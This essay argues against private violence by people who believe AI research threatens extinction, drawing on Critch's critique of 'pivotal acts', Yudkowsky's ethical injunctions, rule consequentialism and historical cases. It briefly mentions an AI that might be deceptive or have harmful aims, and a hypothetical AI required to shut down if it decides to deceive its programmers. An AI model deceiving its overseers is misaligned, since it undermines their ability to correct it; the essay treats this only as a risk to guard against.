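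It might also matter who is trying to change the world. Häggström thinks developers must show that a model is safe before they release it, and people who want to leave things as they are don't seem to need similar proof. This counts against AI companies, which want to transform society, but it is the least reliable of these differences, because slaveholders also defended the status quo, and today's status quo includes diseases that AI might cure. A better reason for caution is that extinction is permanent, whereas a company can resume a paused project. But a pause also does permanent harm to people who die waiting for a cure.

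These differences make violence harder to justify than lawful business, but they also make an AI company's mistakes more dangerous than an activist's. Neither side can conclude from them that its own judgement is free from bias.

### Pivotal acts

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch criticized a plan in which a developer would use force. Its supporters claim that AGI, meaning AI with general abilities like a person's, could cause human extinction. Even if the first group to build AGI makes it safe, they say, another will eventually build an unsafe version. They conclude that the first group should use its AI to shut down every other project, by sabotage or threats if necessary. People call such a plan a "pivotal act" because one group would change the world's course by itself.

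Critch accepted both premises but not the conclusion. A group with such powerful AI, or even an earlier version of it, could show influential outsiders what the AI can do. Those outsiders could then help regulate everyone, so the group wouldn't need to act alone. Ruth makes a similar mistake if she concludes "I must stop it" from "somebody must stop this research".

Critch also thought that merely planning a pivotal act would do harm. Rivals would fear for their property and safety and race harder. The group planning it would have trouble cooperating with outsiders, and its members would begin to distrust each other as it grew. Once the group had the technology, it would feel pressure to use it before anyone could interfere. Critch objected to AI developers planning how to shut down dangerous AI in an emergency, though not to humanity having some means of doing so. One of his reasons was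 that the AI they used to invade other groups' property might itself be deceptive or have harmful aims.

Some readers thought he was too hopeful about institutions. One wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, and that telling someone this is the United Nations' job is no use if the United Nations can't be persuaded to care. The objection has some merit, but Ruth could say the same about her government, and despair about institutions doesn't make either of them a better judge of when to use force.

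Critch wrote that the successful AI companies didn't seem to hold this view. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that Anthropic's behaviour now suggests otherwise. On this reading, the company is racing to build the most capable AI it can control, and will then pause to spend its lead on safety research before gambling on a pivotal act. CA23 gives arguments for the strategy, including that it is one of very few complete plans, but considers it deeply flawed, partly because Anthropic's lead will probably be less than a month. This reading is inferred from what the company does, and it conflicts with Amodei's stated preference for laws and international agreements. But any company that expects to be far ahead of everyone else should say in advance who will decide how it uses the resulting power.

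### Restraint for both, or licence for both?

Some activists might draw the opposite lesson from the symmetry and ask why they should have to follow the rules if companies may gamble with everyone's lives. Claims that the companies "brought this on themselves" suggest similar reasoning.

This doesn't follow from the moral-hazard argument. According to step 4, a world-saving belief should raise the standard of justification for whoever holds it. If the director has such a belief, he should also meet a higher standard, but that doesn't lower Ruth's. His lie about the accidents makes him less trustworthy and might affect whether he is liable to defensive force, but it doesn't make her forecast more accurate or an attack more likely to work.

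Ruth and the director would also both find it unacceptable to permit each to attack the other. If the director's recklessness permitted Ruth to attack him, her threat to his vaccine would permit him to have her attacked, provided he was equally sure of his cause. Each attack would give the other side a reason to retaliate. Mowshowitz therefore treats calls for violence against AI's critics as no better than calls for violence against its builders.

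Restraint requires more of companies than of activists. Both should reject violence and tell the public the truth about the danger. Because their mistakes could harm far more people, companies should also accept outside checks they don't control and slow down when they can't show that a model is safe.

Companies will object that restraint puts whoever goes first at a disadvantage. An activist who gives up violence loses little, because it probably wouldn't have worked, while a company that pauses alone may let a careless rival take the lead. This is a reason to want rules that bind every company, and how a company responds to such rules is a test of whether it means what it says. If the director tells Ruth that he would stop as long as every other laboratory had to, she can ask him to support a law requiring them all to stop.

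## Should believers bind themselves to a rule without exceptions?

Ruth could promise never to use violence for her cause, whatever she later believes about the laboratory. If an attack really were the only way to prevent the pandemic, she would keep her word and people would die. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that even someone who cares only about consequences should accept this kind of risk.

### The argument from untrustworthy judgement

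*Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* begins with a guess about evolution. A rebel who sincerely thinks himself better than a corrupt ruler may overthrow the ruler and then use his new power to benefit himself, without ever having planned to. If people who behaved this way left more descendants, we may have inherited both the righteousness and the corruption that follows it. Yudkowsky calls this running on "corrupted hardware". His argument then goes roughly as follows:

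1. People sometimes feel that an act is righteous when it mainly serves themselves.
2. They can't tell this feeling apart from an accurate judgement that the act is right.
3. So the feeling that a terrible act is justified this time is weak evidence that it is.
4. So people who want good consequences should keep to a rule against such acts, even when breaking it seems to do more good.

In the earlier example, violence seems justified on fifty occasions in a thousand but is justified on only one of those fifty. So when an attack seems justified to Ruth, the chance that it is rises from 0.1 per cent to 2 per cent. Her feeling is some evidence, but she is still 98 per cent likely to be wrong.

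Yudkowsky's rule forbids murder for the good of the group even when it would benefit the group. If the rule covered only murders that seem to benefit the group, people would answer that theirs really would. He defends the rule by its consequences, although it sounds like a moral constraint. He argues that when human beings reason that the end justifies the means, the results are awful, so they shouldn't reason that way. He would not want the same rule for an artificial intelligence that lacked the human bias and made accurate estimates.

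In *Ethical Injunctions* (2008), Yudkowsky uses the title phrase for rules against doing something even when it seems right. One of his examples is never to murder an innocent person who has helped you, because you are far more likely to have made a mistake than to have found a case where you should. A second reason for such rules is that some kinds of act occasionally go disastrously wrong for reasons the person never considered. A liar, for instance, has to protect the lie from every fact that might expose it. Yudkowsky accepts that breaking a rule sometimes turns out well, but nobody can know beforehand when it will, just as nobody can know which lottery ticket will win.

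Ruth might reply that she now knows about her bias and can allow for it. If she tends to overestimate q by 0.2, she can subtract 0.2 and act on the result. But she still wants to attack, so she may go over her evidence again, arrive at 0.85 instead of 0.6, and get 0.65 after the correction. Yudkowsky similarly doubts that reasoning about one's own bias is free from bias. He has also noticed that people who revise their ethics almost always make them laxer, although a complicated world might call for stricter ones. At the very least, he says, people should work out whether they are wiser than their rules before they are tempted to break them.

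### Does the argument undermine itself?

The evolutionary premise is the weakest part. Yudkowsky says only that people "may have evolved" this pattern, and he offers no evidence that it helped anyone's ancestors reproduce. Rulers might abuse power just because they have more opportunities. The story also fits a revolutionary leader, or the founder of an AI company, better than it fits Ruth, who would gain no power from an attack and would probably go to prison. She might gain her friends' admiration, but that is a much smaller reward.

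The argument doesn't depend on evolution, because it needs only a bias towards excusing harm, whatever its origin. The experiments on self-justification give some support for such a bias, mainly in lying. Which rule the argument supports depends on the direction of the bias. Yudkowsky imagines creatures that greatly overestimate the harm their selfish acts do to others. They would need the opposite rule, or they would be afraid to breathe in case they used up someone else's oxygen. If people were generally too timid about resisting evil, the same reasoning would support a rule in favour of resisting.

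Another difficulty is that Ruth would be using her own judgement to choose the rule. If she can't trust it about an attack, it is unclear why she should trust it about a lifelong promise. Fanatics also bind themselves, for instance by vowing never to compromise with an enemy.

But Ruth can choose a rule under better conditions than she could decide on an attack. She can do it when she is calm, and discuss it openly with people who reject her forecast. Opponents such as the director would welcome her promise not to attack anyone, whereas only her allies would welcome a vow never to compromise. So she can rely on other people's judgement as well as her own, which makes the objection much less serious for a ban on violence than for most rules a zealot might adopt.

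Yudkowsky himself doubts that an injunction can be absolute. In 1944 Knut Haukelid and three other saboteurs boarded a Norwegian ferry carrying heavy water for Germany's nuclear research. A watchman found them, believed their story that they were fleeing the Gestapo, and let them stay. Haukelid considered warning him but decided it might endanger the mission. The ferry sank and eighteen people died. Yudkowsky notes that Germany very likely wouldn't have built a bomb anyway, yet he "can't say a word against" what Haukelid did. The case is hard for a rule against harming innocent people who have helped you, but less so for a rule against unilateral violence, because the saboteurs were acting during a war and had asked for and received approval from London.

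### Hare's two levels

The philosopher R. M. Hare reached a similar position by separating two levels of thinking, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*. At the critical level, an "archangel", Hare's term for a person with unlimited knowledge and no bias, would work out which act best satisfies everyone's preferences. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles approved through critical thinking. Everyone uses both levels at different times.

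Hare distinguished the good that would result if people actually conformed to a principle from the good that results when they accept it and try to conform. A principle that permits adultery when a marriage is already breaking up might do more good than a complete ban if everyone applied it correctly. But many would-be adulterers are good at persuading themselves that a marriage is breaking up, so the complete ban may work better.

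The same distinction applies to violence. In the example, the principle "attack only when it is justified" would do some good if people followed it perfectly, but far more harm if biased people accepted it. "Never attack" is therefore the better principle to teach, even though an archangel would break it once.

Critics including Bernard Williams doubted that one person can think at both levels. If Ruth believes that killing is wrong only because a ban usually works out best, that belief may not restrain her when she is tempted. Hare replied that a military commander can keep his tactics, his general principles and the aim of victory in mind at once. The comparison is not very reassuring, because a good commander drops a principle when he sees that following it will lose him the battle. Hare also wanted people to feel discomfort at breaking a principle, and this discomfort would restrain Ruth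 better than knowing that the principle usually works. But she would have to feel that killing is wrong in a way that her own theory doesn't support.

### Hooker's clause for disasters

Brad Hooker, a rule consequentialist, holds that an act is wrong if it breaks the best code of rules, even if the act does more good. The best code is, roughly, the one that would do the most good if nearly everyone in each new generation grew up accepting it. Critics have objected that such a code would turn into a list of exceptions, starting with "don't steal, except when stealing does more good". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* gives Hooker's reply that people would be tempted to convince themselves that each exception applies to them. Exceptions also make other people feel less safe, and a long list of them is hard to teach.

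An older edition of the entry adds that people might stop trusting each other if they knew everyone was calculating the overall good case by case. John Harsanyi thought trust would break down, while Peter Singer and David Lewis thought it would not.

Hooker's code nevertheless includes one very broad exception, which requires people to prevent disasters even by breaking other rules. Without it, he would have to forbid a lie that saved a city. In *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, Woollard (2022) explains that what counts as a disaster depends on the rule in question. Preventing one death justifies breaking a promise, but not cutting off another person's legs. She doubts that the best code would set an exact threshold for each rule, because people would struggle to see a great moral difference between saving, say, 1,000 people and saving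 999. In her view, this vagueness counts in favour of Hooker's theory.

Vagueness may be harmless when someone is deciding whether to break a promise, but it is more dangerous when people are deciding whether to kill, because they can interpret a vague clause to suit themselves. Hooker's warning about exceptions and temptation therefore seems to apply to his own disaster clause.

Whether that is enough to keep private violence out of the clause depends on the numbers. Suppose that 10,000 people each believe that only their own use of force can prevent a billion deaths, and that one of them is right. If the clause permits them all to act and each of the others kills ten people, about 100,000 people die and a billion are saved. A consequentialist would have to favour the clause. But suppose that the one who is right has only a one in 20,000 chance of succeeding. The clause then saves 50,000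 lives in expectation, half as many as the others take, and the result is worse still if some of the mistaken attacks bring a catastrophe closer.

So enormous stakes can distort the choice of a rule just as they distort the choice of an act. A consequentialist who wants to bind Ruth has to show both that believers are biased and that a lone attacker has very little chance of preventing a catastrophe. The evidence on violence makes the second claim likely but doesn't prove it.

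### Why a world-saving belief always reaches the threshold

Threshold deontology is the view that moral constraints hold until following them would have sufficiently terrible results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* gives the example of torturing one innocent person to save others from a hidden nuclear device. If the threshold lies between two lives and a thousand, a person may torture to save a thousand people but not to save two. In one version, the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong, so it takes more to justify a killing than a lie.

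Philosophers have found it hard to explain why a rule against killing should give way at one number of lives instead of another. A threshold also has odd results near the boundary. If it is a thousand lives and 999 people are in danger, someone could endanger one more person and thereby become free to kill an innocent person to save them all.

Ruth doesn't have to put anyone in danger to reach the threshold, because the billion deaths she forecasts are already a million times a threshold of a thousand. Raising the threshold for graver wrongs makes no difference, since a billion is enough for the lie, the forgery and the killing. Even if she thinks the attack has only a one-in-a-million chance of saving those people, that is 1,000 lives in expectation, which just reaches the threshold. If it fell slightly short, she could revise her estimate. The constraint was supposed to stop people from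 sacrificing some lives whenever that would save more, but it doesn't restrain anyone who believes she is saving the world.

One repair is to require strong evidence as well as a large number. In the torture example, the philosopher stipulates that the device exists and that torture will reveal it. Ruth, however, doesn't know that the research will start a pandemic or that an attack would prevent it. Requiring strong evidence is an improvement, because a bigger catastrophe would no longer compensate for a weaker forecast. But if Ruth decides whether the evidence is strong enough, she may judge it as generously as she judged q.

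An absolutist avoids the problem by having no threshold. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", which most people read as an exaggeration. Ruth reads it literally and sees it as a strong reason to reject absolutism. Elizabeth Anscombe went further, holding that a truly moral person wouldn't even consider breaking such a norm to avert disaster. Her view doesn't help someone who is already considering it, though it may describe an admirable person.

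### Brown, Stauffenberg and Mandela

The hardest objections to a rule without exceptions come from history. On 21 May 1856, supporters of slavery sacked the anti-slavery town of Lawrence, Kansas. On the night of 24 May, the abolitionist John Brown and seven followers took five pro-slavery settlers from their cabins along Pottawatomie Creek and killed them. None of the five owned slaves. The killings set off months of raids and reprisals.

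In October 1859 John Brown seized the federal armoury at Harpers Ferry in Virginia, hoping to start a movement that would free the enslaved by force. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery himself, had refused to join and warned Brown that he was walking into a trap. One of the first people Brown's men shot dead was Heyward Shepherd, a free Black railway worker. Virginia hanged Brown that December, and many Northerners mourned him as a martyr.

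On 20 July 1944 Claus von Stauffenberg, a German army officer, tried to kill Hitler with a bomb. Hitler survived, but four other people were killed. Stauffenberg's fellow conspirators had chosen a head of state and a chancellor for a new government. Henning von Tresckow, a leader of the plot, had urged them to go ahead even if they were likely to fail, to show the world that Germans had dared to resist.

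The African National Congress (ANC) had sought rights for Black South Africans mostly peacefully since 1912. In March 1960 the police killed 69 people at a protest in Sharpeville, and the government then banned the ANC. The following year its leaders debated whether to give up non-violence. Their president, Albert Luthuli, was reluctant, and they compromised by letting Nelson Mandela form a separate armed organization. It began a campaign of sabotage in December 1961. Mandela said at his trial in 1964 that they had chosen sabotage over guerrilla war, terrorism and open revolution because it did not involve loss of life. The ANC's later attacks did kill civilians, and South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission held it responsible for gross human rights violations.

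| | Lawful channels | The wrong | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown at Pottawatomie | Closed to enslaved people, partly open to Brown | Slavery, in plain view | Brown and a small band |
| The July 1944 plot | Closed to everyone | War and mass murder, under way | A network of officers and civilians |
| The ANC in 1961 | Closed to the Black majority | Apartheid, in plain view | Its leaders, after long debate |
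| Ruth | Open | A pandemic that she predicts | Ruth |

People could have known most of this at the time. Even those who didn't share the militants' views could check that enslaved people couldn't vote, that Hitler had abolished elections and that South Africa had banned the ANC. By contrast, Ruth thinks her lawful channels are closed because two laboratories ignored her petitions, but she can still vote, publish, sue and campaign for a law.

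Nobody could have known whether the violence would help, and none of the three efforts achieved its immediate aim. Few enslaved people joined Brown, Hitler survived and executed many of the plotters, and the South African police arrested most of the sabotage campaign's leaders within two years. Brown's raid may have hastened the Civil War, which ended slavery and killed more than 600,000 people, but he had expected a quite different outcome. These cases therefore support a consequentialist defense of violence less than their fame suggests. They are better evidence that people can have a right to resist when they are unlikely to win.

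The ANC's decision in 1961 looks the most defensible of these cases, because its leaders debated it and tried to avoid killing anyone. Pottawatomie is the least defensible. Brown was right that slavery was an enormous wrong, but dragging five men from their homes and killing them freed nobody, and it is close to what the moral-hazard argument predicts a person with a just cause will do.

However, a collective decision can't be essential in every case. Georg Elser, a carpenter, worked alone on a plan to kill Hitler with a bomb in November 1939, hoping to prevent a greater war. Hitler left the hall early, and the bomb killed eight other people. Many Germans now honour Elser, and a rule that permitted Stauffenberg's attempt but condemned Elser's only because he acted alone would be hard to defend.

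Anyone who thinks he has found a tyrant can invoke an exception for tyrants. John Wilkes Booth stood among the militia guarding John Brown's gallows in 1859. Just over five years later he murdered Abraham Lincoln, whom he considered a tyrant. Defenders of exceptions tend to remember Stauffenberg, who tried to kill Hitler, but they also need to consider assassins like Booth.

### Camus on killing without justification

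The French writer Albert Camus tried to accept that rebels may have to kill while still denying them permission to do so. His play *The Just Assassins* (1949) is about Ivan Kaliayev, a Russian Socialist Revolutionary who set out in 1905 to kill the Grand Duke Sergei. Kaliayev held back when he saw two children in the carriage. He killed the Grand Duke two days later, refused to ask for mercy and went to the gallows. In the play, a comrade named Stepan is angry that he spared the children, because thousands of others will starve if the revolution fails. Stepan's reasoning is very similar to Ruth's.

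Camus's *The Rebel* (1951) examines how people reason themselves into killing. He argues that if nothing is true or good, effectiveness becomes the only principle and murder has a "privileged position". Ruth is not a nihilist, but she reaches much the same conclusion by treating every scruple as too small to count. *Camus on Violence and Murder in The Rebel* describes the dilemma that follows for Camus. Rebels unite in refusing death, so killing destroys the basis of their revolt, but refusing to kill may leave the oppression in place.

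Camus leaves the dilemma unresolved. He admired Kaliayev's group because they regarded murder as "necessary and inexcusable". *Camus and Political Violence* (2018) places Kaliayev at the centre of what it calls a limited defence of political violence. Kaliayev accepted his own death partly in exchange for the life he took. This idea of exchange limits killing, since each person has only one life to give.

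Willingness to die is a poor test of whether to kill. Kaliayev's death did not undo his killing of the Grand Duke, and many mass murderers are willing to die. Camus's view is also unclear as advice, because someone told that a killing is both necessary and inexcusable still doesn't know whether to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a similar complaint about theories that condemn an act and praise the person who does it.

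Camus's refusal to justify the killing is more useful as an attitude to rules. If Kaliayev's act was inexcusable, the next assassin can't cite it as a precedent. Courts can do the same by convicting a person who broke the law for a good reason and then reducing the sentence. The law stays free of exceptions, and anyone who thinks her case is exceptional must act without a promise of forgiveness.

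### An absolute public rule or narrow exceptions

After the attack on Altman's home, Mowshowitz wrote that political violence is never acceptable, with "No exceptions". If that applies to all of history, then Stauffenberg was wrong to try to kill Hitler, which few people would accept. But the rule has advantages for a campaign in a country with elections and courts, and any list of exceptions would weaken them.

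One advantage of a rule without exceptions is that other people can trust those who keep it. LessWrong's *Ethical injunction* gives the example of a murderer who confesses to a priest only because he expects the priest to stay silent. If priests reported murders, murderers wouldn't confess, so there would be nothing to report. Ruth has a similar reason to keep a rule against violence. A worried technician may tell her about his laboratory's accidents because he is sure she will never attack it. If her campaign made an exception for sufficiently dangerous laboratories, the staff of those laboratories would have the most reason to avoid her.

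Another argument for an absolute rule is that people can enforce it without judging anyone's reasons. *You can't trust violence* describes how its author, who is worried about AI, personally called AI companies to warn their security teams when Sam Kirchner disappeared. A colleague who believed in exceptions might first have wondered whether Kirchner was right. An absolute rule also reassures possible targets. Yudkowsky's point about predictable force in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* applies to exceptions too, because if an exception depends on Ruth's private forecast, the director can never learn how to avoid triggering it.

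The main reason to state exceptions is honesty. If Ruth says "never, anywhere" but would have helped Stauffenberg, she is saying something she doesn't believe, and her critics will ask what other exceptions she would make. Some consequentialists would accept this dishonesty and teach the public a stricter rule than they hold themselves. That is a bad policy for a movement whose members are already tempted to lie for the cause.

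Ruth can avoid the problem by limiting where the rule applies instead of listing exceptions to it. Her campaign could forbid all violence for as long as its members can vote, publish and go to court, and say that it isn't judging the German resistance. This is still a condition, and someone could abuse it by claiming that a rigged election or one bad ruling had left no legal way to act. But it depends on public facts about the country, which people who reject Ruth's forecast can check, and not on how many deaths she expects. Raising her estimate from a billion to eight billion would change nothing. If the government did abolish elections, violence wouldn't automatically become permissible. Her campaign would face the question that the ANC's leaders debated in 1961, and an attack would still need a target who was liable to it and some chance of working.

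Ruth may still be tempted to decide that the condition no longer holds. In *Ethical Injunctions*, Yudkowsky imagines an unfinished AI that must shut down if it ever decides to deceive its programmers, without first recalculating whether shutting down is a good idea. Ruth can make a similar arrangement while she is calm by asking Omar to call the police if she ever starts planning an attack, and not to let her argue him out of it.
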